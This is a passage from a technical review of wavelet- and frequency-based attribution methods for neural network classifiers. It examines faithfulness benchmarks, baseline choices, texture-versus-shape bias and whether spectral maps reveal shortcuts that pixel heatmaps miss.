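With a baseline of zero, integrated WAM and pixel integrated gradients start from identical information about the network, yet in the table integrated WAM scores 0.373 and pixel integrated gradients scores 0.001. Unless the two implementations differ in some other way, the gap must come from how the features group this information and from what the test adds and removes.

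The pixel score of 0.001 is also surprisingly low, about what a random order would get. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), which uses a different model and protocol, pixel integrated gradients score between 0.33 and 0.35 on insertion minus deletion, well above Grad-CAM at about 0.2. The test set-up can evidently change both the scores and the ranking of methods.

Wavelet-based attribution doesn't always score well for faithfulness. On three-dimensional scans of adrenal glands, with a ResNet classifier, SmoothGrad scored 0.115, while the two versions of WAM scored −0.224 and −0.279.

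To separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the basis, one would run the same test with orderings that ignore the model:

- A random order in each basis. Its insertion minus deletion is zero on average, but its separate insertion and deletion scores would show how easily the network recognises partial images in that basis.
- An order by size, with the largest coefficients first. In an orthonormal wavelet basis, this gives the closest approximation to the image for any number of coefficients.
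- An order by scale, from coarse to fine.

If ordering coefficients by size alone scored 0.3, the attributions would account for less than 0.1 of WAM's result. This control matters most for the integrated version, whose attributions include coefficient size. The smoothed version's attributions don't include it, yet that version had the higher insertion score, so size is unlikely to explain the whole result.

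The benchmark includes none of these orderings. It also leaves out CartoonX, ShearletX and WCAM, which work with wavelets or shearlets and would have been natural comparisons.

### CartoonX's rate-distortion curves

Kolek and colleagues included random orderings of the features when they evaluated CartoonX. They explained 100 random ImageNet photographs with several methods, kept only the highest-ranked features and replaced the rest with noise. The rate is the share of features kept, and the distortion is the distance between the network's original and new output probabilities.

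CartoonX's distortion fell fastest at low rates and rose fastest in the reverse test, which replaced the highest-ranked features first. At every penalty tested, CartoonX also achieved lower distortion with sparser masks than a pixel version of the same optimisation.

A random order of wavelet coefficients was no more efficient than a random order of pixels, which is evidence that switching to wavelets is not enough to produce a good curve. But a random order does not use the main advantage of wavelets, that a few coarse coefficients describe most of the picture. With the Haar wavelet and five scales, a 256 by 256 photograph has 64 approximation coefficients, and a random 5% of all coefficients would include about three of them. Taking the coarsest coefficients first would give a complete 32 by 32 pixel thumbnail from only 1.6% of the coefficients.

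The comparison again leaves out a ranking of coefficients by size, as used in image compression. CartoonX also has an advantage over methods such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which were not designed to minimise distortion under the kind of noise used in the test, as CartoonX was.

### The pointing game

The pointing game tests whether an explanation highlights the right object. A method scores a hit if the highest point on its map lies inside the box that annotators drew around the object. Kasmi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,456 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with 20 classes. The integrated version of WAM scored hits on 59% to 63% of the images, depending on the network, and the smoothed version on 54% to 61%. Grad-CAM scored 44% to 53%, and SmoothGrad about 43%.

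This comparison is fairer than the one using insertion and deletion because all the methods are tested on the same question. But the results for Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ are identical to three decimals on all four networks, although the two methods differ clearly on ImageNet. This may be a mistake in the evaluation. The comparison also doesn't control for photographers' tendency to put objects in the middle of the image.

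The game also needs a single location, so it does not test whether WAM assigns importance to the right scale. And it measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the object itself. If a network recognised ships by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water, and the game would count this as a miss.

### Independent tests with controls

Danese and colleagues tested WCAM, WAM's predecessor, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They included a random map and a map that always marks the centre of the image:

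| Network and map | Deletion | Insertion | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 0.152 | 0.352 | −0.050 |
| ResNet-50, centre | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.184 |
| ResNet-50, WCAM | 0.182 | 0.649 | 0.316 |
| VGG16, random | 0.090 | 0.239 | −0.043 |
| VGG16, centre | 0.169 | 0.507 | 0.172 |
| VGG16, WCAM | 0.167 | 0.573 | 0.317 |

WCAM beat both controls on insertion and μ-Fidelity. On insertion, however, always pointing to the centre achieved about three quarters of WCAM's gain over the random map on ResNet-50, and four fifths on VGG16. (Insertion and deletion differ for the random map, presumably because the two tests use different baselines.)

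WCAM did worse than the random map on deletion. This is probably more a problem with the test than with WCAM, because 11 of the 13 methods compared did worse than random on VGG16. A random map can get a good deletion score without identifying anything important, because removing scattered pixels disturbs the whole image, much like noise, while removing one region leaves the rest intact.

Another test combined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of the class being explained. WCAM placed 57% there, compared with 25% for a random map and 91% for WaFR, the method Danese and colleagues propose. This is good evidence that WCAM's maps depend on the class they explain. But all of these tests treat WCAM as an ordinary heatmap, so they don't test what it indicates about scale.

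Controls can also show that a test is too weak to rank methods. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) applied a deletion test to microscope images of 30 mineral grains and compared each method with random deletion orders. The results neither established a ranking nor showed that the methods were equivalent to random. An explanation that scores well also may not be useful in practice. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and μ-Fidelity were all poor predictors of practical usefulness.

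### What should replace a removed feature?

Every test that removes a feature needs a baseline, and choosing one is especially difficult for frequencies. Cutting off all frequencies above a sharp limit causes ringing, a series of faint ripples beside every edge. The largest ripple overshoots the edge by about 9% of the jump in brightness. Setting the lowest band to zero also removes the average brightness, and half of the 256 filtered copies in I-ASIDE lack that band. The network's output may then drop because the image looks unlike anything in the training data, rather than because useful information is missing.

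Luo and colleagues compared three baselines for I-ASIDE: zeros, random noise and the same frequencies from another photograph. The profiles of a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet v2 were fairly similar with all three. This is reassuring, although two networks are a small sample and the normalised profiles can't show changes in the total.

Explanations of single images appear to be more sensitive to the baseline, since CartoonX's pictures were much less meaningful with zeros than with noise. The two baselines test different things because zeros only remove detail, while noise also adds false detail that the mask may have to keep out. Kolek and colleagues judged the results by eye, but a picture that is easier to understand isn't necessarily more faithful.

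The choice of baseline can determine which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves this for linear models. In the earlier example, the low-frequency wave has a weight of 1 and an amount of 100, and the high-frequency wave has a weight of 5 and an amount of 2. Setting each wave to zero lowers the output by 100 and 10 respectively, so the low-frequency wave should rank first. Adding 0.5 to each wave instead changes the output by 0.5 and 2.5, so the high-frequency wave should rank first. In general, a zero baseline favours integrated gradients and gradient times input, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

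The WAM benchmark uses zeros, which should suit the integrated version. That version did have the better deletion score on all four networks.

In experiments with a ResNet-50, more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs, Picard and colleagues found that changing the baseline reordered the deletion rankings. Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the network's training data. The score therefore mostly reflected how the network handles such images. WAM's lead comes mainly from insertion. Partial wavelet images may be closer to a network's training data than partial pixel images, which would be an advantage for explanation but would also make the comparison less fair.

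Picard and colleagues suggest generating a separate baseline image for each network. This image produces no activity at the input to the network's last layer but contains each frequency in the average amount found in the dataset. These baselines removed information with less distortion than the usual ones. They could also be worth trying with wavelets, since their mix of coarse and fine detail would be realistic.

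### Can the mother wavelet make no difference?

Kasmi and colleagues report image scores that agree to eight decimal places across three kinds of mother wavelet, with an insertion score of 0.422 and a deletion score of 0.078. Their insertion scores for sound range from 0.438 to 0.446. They explain that the sound scores vary because the reconstruction depends on the wavelet, and that identical reconstructions give identical explanations.

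Insertion and deletion depend on all the partial images as well as the complete photograph. The three wavelets rebuild the same complete photograph, but their partial images should differ. Removing fine Haar details turns a smooth ramp into steps, while removing fine Daubechies details leaves the middle of the ramp smooth. The square blocks in CartoonX's Haar pictures show the same stepping effect on photographs.

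Averaging over 1,000 photographs can't hide such differences at this precision. If the test has 100 steps, changing one probability by 0.001 at one step for one photograph moves the average by 0.00000001, which is visible in the eighth decimal. Thousands of changes would have to cancel almost perfectly for the averages to match. More likely, all three runs used the same wavelet by mistake, or the evaluation somehow bypassed the choice of wavelet. The result is therefore weak evidence that WAM is insensitive to the mother wavelet.

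### Do the explanations change when the network does?

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in 2018 after noticing that some heatmaps depend mostly on the image. Kasmi and colleagues applied it to WAM with a ResNet-18 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They reset the layers one by one, starting with the layer closest to the image, and measured the correlation between the new and original explanations.

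The correlation fell significantly for both versions of WAM, so the scores depend on the network's weights. Passing this check is necessary for a faithful explanation, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct.

The integrated version of WAM changed less, which Kasmi and colleagues attribute to the preference for coarse scales that they also see in random networks. But the integrated score includes each coefficient's size, so two unrelated networks could produce similar rankings from the same photograph. Measuring the correlation between WAM's scores and the coefficient sizes would show how much of the similarity comes from the image.

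### Do untrained networks prefer coarse detail?

Luo and colleagues disagree with Kasmi and colleagues about random networks. Luo's group randomised the weights of several architectures, found roughly uniform I-ASIDE profiles and concluded that untrained networks do not rely on some frequencies more than others. Their robustness score uses a uniform profile as its reference point, so the disagreement also matters for trained networks.

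Both results could be correct, because the methods measure different things. Suppose an untrained network responds equally strongly to coarse and fine coefficients, with random signs. If a photograph contains 100 units of coarse detail and 2 of fine detail, their contributions might be −100 and +2. An explanation that compares absolute values would assign 98% of the importance to the coarse detail, even though the network is equally sensitive to both.

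I-ASIDE instead measures how much each band raises the log-probability of the correct class, averaged over many photographs. An untrained network's output is unrelated to the correct labels, so coarse detail raises the probability of the correct class for some photographs and lowers it for others. These effects roughly cancel, and every band gets a value near zero. A flat profile would then mean that no band helps the network identify the correct class, although some bands may still affect its output much more than others.

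I-ASIDE normalises its values, so 0.002, 0.003 and 0.001 produce the same profile as 2, 3 and 1. Publishing the unnormalised values would show whether the bands in an untrained network have equal effects or almost none.

The features also differ. For a 224-pixel image, the lowest of eight equal I-ASIDE bands reaches about 14 cycles per image, which covers several of the coarser wavelet scales. I-ASIDE could miss that a classifier relies on some frequencies in that range more than others.

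Running the integrated version of WAM on untrained networks with white noise as the input could test how much of the coarse preference comes from the photographs, because white noise has coefficients that are, on average, equally large at every scale in an orthonormal basis. If the average score per coefficient were no longer higher at coarse scales, the preference would come from the photographs. If it were still higher, the network's architecture would be a more likely cause.

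## Does reliance on high frequencies mean reliance on texture?

A high score for fine scales does not necessarily mean that a network recognises texture, because the fine detail of a photograph includes the outlines of objects as well as textures such as fur, weave and skin. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) gives a common description, in which high frequencies typically capture texture patterns and sharp transitions, while low frequencies represent general structure. An object's outline is one of these sharp transitions, but it is part of the object's shape.

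### Texture and shape in conflict

The usual definitions of texture and shape don't refer to frequency. They come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. A picture filled with bottles is therefore a texture, although a single bottle is an object. Shape is the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside the outline.

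Geirhos and colleagues built 1,280 "cue-conflict" images with style transfer, an algorithm that applies the texture of one picture to another. A typical image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a ResNet-50. AlexNet, the most shape-biased of the four main networks, reached 42.9%.

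They then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helps identify the object. The network's shape bias rose to 81%.

### Does the result still hold?

Later work found that the test images exaggerate the texture bias. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so texture fills more of the image than shape does. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) faded the background in from white and found that a ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background became more visible. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), masking the background raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did.

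Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the images are hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose any of the 1,000 classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues made separate pictures of clear shapes and clear textures, and scored networks by how highly they ranked the correct label. On these pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no preference (a texture share of 0.49, against 0.77 on the older images), while DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) preferred shape.

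Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time. They smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves strong edges, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid disturbs global shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disturbs local shape. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
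|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, but their comparison isn't quite even. By their own measures, the smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. They also measure texture partly by high-frequency energy, which assumes some of the link between high frequencies and texture.

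Texture bias still appears in newer experiments. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders favoured texture on its own cue-conflict images, while models trained with guidance from language moved towards shape. The bias evidently depends on the training and the test, so a neural network's reliance on fine detail does not necessarily mean that it relies on texture.

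### The same texture in different bands

An image whose left half is black and whose right half is white has no texture, yet its Fourier transform contains waves of 1, 3, 5, 7 and more cycles per image, up to the finest the image can hold. Their amplitude is inversely proportional to their frequency. Waves above 8 cycles carry about 5% of the energy, excluding the average brightness, and removing them blurs the boundary between the halves.

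Texture can also be low-frequency, as with broad stripes. Suppose a close-up of a zebra shows 10 pairs of light and dark stripes across the width of a 224-pixel image. These 10 cycles per image fall in the lowest of eight equal frequency bands. If the photographer moves four times as far away, the zebra's coat is the same, but its stripes now have a frequency of 40 cycles per image, which falls in the third band. In a wavelet transform, they move two scales finer.

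Shrinking the second photograph from 448 to 224 pixels also moves the stripes one wavelet scale finer, because wavelet scales are measured in pixels and each cycle now covers 5.6 pixels instead of 11.2. The stripes still have 40 cycles per image.

Scale has a more stable meaning in aerial photographs, where every pixel covers a known distance on the ground. In Kasmi and colleagues' example, each pixel covers 20 cm, so the finest wavelet scale describes details of 20 to 40 cm. They examined a classifier that recognised a solar panel in one image but missed it in a less noisy image of the same panel. The wavelet scores suggested that the network had relied on noise at the finest scales, which is high-frequency content but is not part of the panel's shape or surface.

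### Magnitude and phase

A band's energy depends only on the magnitudes of its waves, while the layout of an image depends mostly on the waves' phases. An edge appears where waves of many frequencies all change from dark to light at the same place. Shifting each wave by a random amount preserves its magnitude but replaces the edge with a pattern spread over the whole image.

Two signals of four pixels show how much phase can change:

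(6, 2, 2, 2) = 3 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0, −1, 0) + 1 × (1, −1, 1, −1)

(4, 4, 0, 4) = 3 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0, −1, 0) − 1 × (1, −1, 1, −1)

The first is a bright dot on a dark background, and the second is a dark dot on a light background, two pixels further along. Both contain the same amount of every frequency. They differ only in the phase of the finest wave, which is shifted by half a cycle.

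Photographs also tend to have similar magnitudes, because their energy falls similarly with frequency. An image that combines one photograph's phases with another's magnitudes therefore usually looks like the first. Magnitudes alone capture some textures fairly well, such as sand or fine grain, but capturing a brick wall also requires phase, because the joints between bricks are edges.

Wang and colleagues compared the average spectra of their classes using magnitudes alone, so they could not detect differences in layout. Methods that filter out a band remove both its magnitudes and its phases. If the prediction then fails, the network may have relied on the strength of the fine detail or on its arrangement, and the band's score does not distinguish between the two.

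### Minimal images

Kasmi and colleagues make the most direct claim that a wavelet explanation reveals texture bias. They optimise a mask over an image's wavelet coefficients for 500 steps, much as CartoonX does, but replace the removed coefficients with zeros instead of noise. They call the result a minimal image, and vary α, the penalty for keeping coefficients, from 0 to 100.

In tests on 1,000 images, the method could zero out as many as 90% of the coefficients while keeping the class score about the same or higher. Kasmi and colleagues write that the minimal images show the same texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues found in ordinary ResNets.

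The formula in the paper does not match this description. It reads

minimise: f(W⁻¹(z ⊙ m)) + α · ‖m‖₁

where f is the class score, so it looks for a mask that lowers the score. Suppose the score is 3m₁ − 2m₂, which is 1 for the full image, and α is 1. The printed formula then keeps only the second coefficient, which counts against the class, and the score falls to −2. With a minus sign in front of f, the best mask keeps only the first coefficient, and the score rises to 3. The second version fits the reported results, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

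A sparsity of 90% is also weaker evidence for texture than it sounds, because the two finest scales contain almost 94% of an image's coefficients. A mask that deleted both scales and kept everything coarser would exceed 90% sparsity, but the picture would be blurred and have no fine texture. The evidence for texture is therefore the appearance of the pictures, which Kasmi and colleagues judged by eye.

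That textured appearance is ambiguous. The penalty discourages the mask from keeping fine detail, so if detail survives on an animal's coat, that is some evidence that the network uses it. But Kasmi and colleagues also describe edges as essential, and report that as the penalty grows, the background disappears first, then colour, and only later the object's shape. How textured a picture looks may also depend on the mother wavelet.

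They did not compute minimal images for a shape-biased network, although they suggest it as a next step. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet would be a natural choice. If its minimal images looked just as textured, the texture would come from the photographs and the masking procedure, and would be weak evidence about the network's bias.

### Training that separates the two

The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet is more shape-biased than the ordinary network, but in one test it depended more on fine detail. Geirhos and colleagues found that it was more robust to almost every distortion they tried, but less robust to blur. They suggest that paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies and that the network relies on sharp edges. If relying on high frequencies meant relying on texture, a more shape-biased network should depend less on fine detail.

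Adversarial training shifts networks towards low frequencies, so it tests the question from the other direction. Using a newer benchmark with clearer images, Kim and colleagues found that 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed no significant change in their preference between shape and texture. On the older cue-conflict images, the same networks appeared much more shape-biased, so the answer depends on which benchmark one trusts.

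In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that gradually sharpened, as a child's sight does. Early blur alone raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 0.34 to 0.41. Imitating the development of contrast sensitivity, which removes waves too weak to pass a threshold, raised it to 0.73. Many weak waves are high-frequency, so this step also removes fine detail, but it can spare the strong waves that form edges. These figures come from one network per condition and from cue-conflict images, but the large gap suggests that the strength of a detail matters more for shape bias than its frequency alone.

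Frequency shortcuts can also reflect either texture or shape, since Wang and colleagues traced the one for zebras to texture and the one for Siamese cats to shape.

### Which frequencies do people use?

There is some evidence for a link between frequency and shape bias. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) had 14 people and 76 networks sort ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. The photographs were grey, with contrast reduced to 20% of the original, and had noise added. Each noise pattern covered one of seven octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), ranging from very coarse to very fine.

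For each octave, they found the strength of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%, and fitted a bell curve to the results. They call this curve the observer's channel. The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, the same width earlier studies found for recognising letters and striped patterns. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise both coarser and finer than the human channel, which people could ignore, therefore lowered the networks' accuracy.

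Networks with narrower channels had a higher shape bias on the images from Geirhos and colleagues. Channel width alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and adding centre frequency and peak sensitivity raised this to 51%.

The correlation is substantial, but it doesn't show that texture and high frequencies are the same thing. A wide channel extends to both lower and higher frequencies, so a network can differ greatly from the human pattern because coarse noise disturbs it. Half of the variation also remains unexplained, and the problems with the cue-conflict images affect the shape-bias scores. Adding noise measures sensitivity, and Subramanian and colleagues note that removing frequencies gives different results in people.

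These findings do not show whether the link is causal. Researchers could test this by measuring the shape bias of the networks that Shao and colleagues trained to favour the human band, to see whether the change in frequency made them rely more on shape.

### What a band score says about texture

A high contribution from a fine scale is evidence that the network's output depends on detail of that size in the image. High sensitivity is weaker evidence, because the image may contain hardly any such detail. Neither score shows whether the detail is texture, and Şirin and colleagues leave to future work the question of which frequencies define which level of texture.

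Wavelet scores also have locations, which can help distinguish shape from texture. Fine-scale scores that follow an animal's outline suggest reliance on shape, while scores spread evenly over its flank suggest reliance on texture. With a mask of the object, one could add up the scores along the outline and those inside it separately. This separation is imperfect because contours inside the outline, such as the folds of an elephant's trunk, also count as shape.

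A stronger test would compare two edits of the photograph, one that smooths the surface pattern but keeps the contours and one that breaks up the contours but keeps the pattern. Both edits should remove the same amount of energy from the band that the explanation marks as important. If smoothing the pattern lowered the class score much more, that would be good evidence that the classifier relies on texture. The test should include both an ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, because a procedure that gave the same result for both would probably be measuring the photographs rather than the classifiers.

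## Do they reveal reliance that pixel heatmaps miss?

The pixel gradient already contains everything that a plain wavelet or Fourier gradient shows, so the practical question is whether people notice something in a spectral map that they would overlook in a heatmap. The best test is to train a network on data in which only certain frequencies identify the class and compare the two kinds of map. Researchers have done this mainly with one-dimensional signals, where a map over time replaces the pixel heatmap.

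### Planted frequencies in signals

Vielhaben and colleagues built signals of 2,560 time points by adding sine waves. The class of a signal depended only on which of four frequencies it contained (5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles per signal), giving 16 classes, including one for signals with none of the four. A small network classified 99.9% of the test signals correctly, or 99.7% when the signals contained strong noise.

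In an example with all four frequencies, relevance over time was spread fairly evenly across the whole signal, while relevance over frequencies had clear peaks at the right four. Vielhaben and colleagues also measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the planted frequencies:

| Explanation | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation over frequencies | 0.94 | 0.80 |
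| Plain gradient over frequencies | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Relevance propagation over time and frequency, short windows | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Relevance propagation over time and frequency, long windows | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Integrated gradients and gradient times input scored the same as relevance propagation because the network was nearly linear. The short windows cover a tenth of the signal and the long ones half. Shorter windows locate events more precisely but make it harder to tell similar frequencies apart.

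The planted waves run through the whole signal, so there is no correct place to mark in time, and the time map has no score. The comparison between time and frequency therefore depends on how the maps look.

Even a perfect score would leave out some of the evidence. To recognise the class with only 5 and 16 cycles, the network also has to detect that 32 and 53 are missing. A missing frequency has a coefficient of zero, so with a zero baseline it receives no attribution, however much its absence affects the classification.

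*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of signals with a method that needs no gradients. It makes 3,000 copies of the signal and removes each frequency from each copy with probability one half. A frequency's score is the average probability of the class over the copies that still contain it.

Suppose a signal contains the planted frequencies 5 and 16, and the network needs both. A random copy contains both a quarter of the time, so an irrelevant frequency scores about 0.25. Half of the copies that contain frequency 5 also contain frequency 16, and vice versa, so each planted frequency scores about 0.5. The map should have two peaks, at 5 and 16, above a flat background.

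FreqRISE ranked the planted frequencies highest in every case. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation over frequencies each found 99.1% of them when the training data had weak noise, but only 52.4% and 63.8% when the noise was strong. The network still classified every test signal correctly with strong noise, so a frequency map can be wrong even when frequency is the right domain to examine.

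Brüsch and colleagues removed the flat background by keeping only the top 0.3% of the scores. That is about four of the 1,281 frequencies, and four is also the largest number of frequencies planted in any signal. Someone explaining an unfamiliar network would not know how many frequencies to keep.

When they explained a network that recognises spoken digits, the frequency view had no general advantage. Integrated gradients had a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.121 over time and 0.150 over frequencies. FreqRISE did best with time and frequency combined, at 0.076. These scores come from removing different kinds of features, so they are only roughly comparable.

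### Time masks without a pattern

*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) explains patterns that recur in a network's internal activity across many signals. It groups similar activity into "concepts" and traces each one back to the input through an inspection layer, over either time or frequency.

In one test, the two classes had peaks in different frequency bands. The time masks showed no interpretable pattern, while the frequency masks highlighted particular bands. One concept matched the high band, and the other combined the middle-high band with frequencies near zero. Holzapfel and colleagues take this to mean that the network combines several components, but the part near zero could also be an error in the explanation.

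The test leaves out competing methods because they work only over time. It also compares a time mask that is a plain gradient with a frequency mask that multiplies the gradient by the signal's spectrum and so hides frequencies the signal doesn't contain. In the test by Vielhaben and colleagues, gradient times input over frequencies scored 0.94 and the plain gradient only 0.51. Multiplying the time mask by the signal would make the comparison fairer, although the relevance of a steady wave would still extend over the whole signal.

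Holzapfel and colleagues also planted short shapes, such as squares and triangles, at particular moments, and the time masks located these well. The frequency view is therefore most useful for cues that are spread across the signal.

Some cues show up in both the frequency map and the time map. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network on spoken digits after adding noise to the recordings of zero. The network then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the speaker had said. In their example, the relevance in the frequency map was below 50 Hz, where the noise was. The time map highlighted the silence before and after the word, which an ordinary network's map did not.

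They conclude that only the frequency view can expose such a shortcut. But relevance in the silent parts is already a good reason to suspect that the network uses something other than speech, and the frequency map then shows what that is.

### Planted cues in images

No one appears to have run a similar test on image classifiers, with a planted frequency and both kinds of map. Wang and colleagues planted frequency bands in artificial images to study what networks learn first, but they did not compare explanations.

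Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in dog photographs and in X-rays of hands and knees. They gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images of other classes, and counted a network as reliant on it if more than 85% of its predictions changed to the class originally given the cue. They did not test spectral explanations.

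When the researchers knew what to look for, pixel heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes, but they worked less well for the blur. A heatmap could mark the stripes because they were confined to one part of the image, whereas a faint wave across the whole frame would be harder to see. The heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a cue that the network did not use.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told only one of two groups about possible false cues. None of the explanations, which included a pixel heatmap method, helped the uninformed group detect that a classifier relied on a planted cue. In the informed group, only explanations based on named concepts helped, and only when the cue was visible.

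A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), found that explanations do contain a significant amount of information about unknown cues. The two results are compatible, because people can fail to notice information that a map contains. Using frequency or wavelet features instead of pixels might make some of it easier to see.

A wavelet map with the usual baseline of zero could completely miss a classifier's reliance on blur, because blur is a lack of fine detail. Suppose the class score is 10 minus the amount of fine detail in the background, and a blurred photograph has none. Integrated gradients then give the fine detail an attribution of 0, because the photograph and the baseline contain the same amount. If the baseline is instead a sharp version of the photograph with 4 units of detail, the attribution is (0 − 4) × (−1) = 4, which is how much the blur raised the class score.

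An image version of the signal tests would be fairly simple to run. One could add a faint wave to every training photograph of one class and check that the network relies on it, as Adebayo and colleagues did for their cues. People who didn't know about the wave would then see either pixel heatmaps or wavelet maps of this network and a normal one, and try to tell which one had the problem. If the wavelet group did better, that would be direct evidence that spectral maps reveal something people miss in heatmaps.

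### Networks that differ in a known way

Another approach is to apply attribution to networks already known to differ. Kasmi and colleagues, for example, used WAM to compare ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets. The project's web page, *Application cases of the Wavelet Attribution Method*, describes the finding that the adversarially trained networks favor coarse scales as recovering "known insights".

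The result is a useful check on WAM, but it doesn't show that pixel heatmaps would have missed the difference, because the main comparison includes none. A heatmap might well have hinted at it. Adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity toward low frequencies, so a picture of the signed pixel gradient should look smoother for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary one. A viewer could notice this without wavelets, but couldn't tell how much each scale contributes.

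The WCAM study has a more direct comparison of maps with and without scale. Kasmi and colleagues measured μ-Fidelity on 100 ImageNet photographs, both for the full WCAM maps and for the spatial maps that remain when the scales are added up:

| Network | With scales | Scales added up |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.197 | 0.016 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.191 | −0.037 |
| MobileNet | 0.105 | 0.020 |
| EfficientNet | 0.187 | −0.016 |

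Without the scales, the correlation between attributed importance and the drop in probability almost disappears. This suggests that the scales contain much of the explanation's information about the prediction.

However, the two columns probably come from different tests, since one version ranks wavelet coefficients and the other ranks parts of the image. Coarse coefficients also matter for nearly every photograph, so a fixed map that marked them might score well without explaining any particular prediction.

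### High frequencies in factory inspection

The clearest image example is an anomaly detector, a model that detects unusual images instead of choosing between classes. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a simple detector that sums the squared pixel differences between a photograph of a product and the most similar photographs of flawless ones. A large total indicates a defect.

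Pixel heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, but they also assigned some relevance to the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then added an inspection layer that used the discrete cosine transform to divide the relevance by both pixel and frequency. Most of the background relevance came from high frequencies.

They tested the consequences by changing how the software shrinks the photographs. The original method skips pixels, which leaves fine-grained variation in the image. The new method smooths the photograph to avoid this. The share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images were of better quality. The F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector based on a neural network, also performed noticeably worse.

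In this case, the heatmap showed that the background mattered, the frequency map suggested why, and the new shrinking method confirmed that the detector depended on fine detail.

The simple detector was also unusually easy to understand. A sum of squared differences is the same over pixels and over the coefficients of a length-preserving transform, so its formula implies that high-frequency noise counts as much as an equally large difference at any other frequency. A deep classifier has no formula that one can read this way. Smoothing also lowers every anomaly score, so some defects may have been missed only because the threshold for reporting them was now too high.

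Pixel-based explanations were enough to find other problems in the same study. They showed that a model pretrained on medical images rated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text printed on them. Like the hospital tag, printed text has a definite place in the image, so finding it did not require a frequency map.

### Solar panels in new aerial images

A field study of solar panels used wavelet explanations to investigate a failure whose cause was uncertain. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2025), in *Space-scale exploration of the poor reliability of deep learning models*, wanted to know why classifiers that find rooftop panels often fail on new images. They had pictures of the same roofs from two providers, Google and the French mapping agency IGN. They trained a ResNet-50 on Google images with 20 cm per pixel and then changed one condition at a time:

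| Test images | F1 score | Panels missed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 20 cm per pixel | 0.98 | 1% |
| Google, outside France | 0.98 | 1% |
| Google, 10 cm per pixel | 0.89 | 19% |
| IGN, 20 cm per pixel | 0.46 | 68% |

The main problem was therefore how the images were made, including the camera, processing and weather. Location made no difference, although the images from outside France came from nearby countries.

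*Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that when the network mistook a veranda or a shade house for a solar panel, the Grad-CAM heatmap marked that object. The heatmap marked no particular region when the network missed a real panel, and it did not show what had changed between the two pictures of the same roof.

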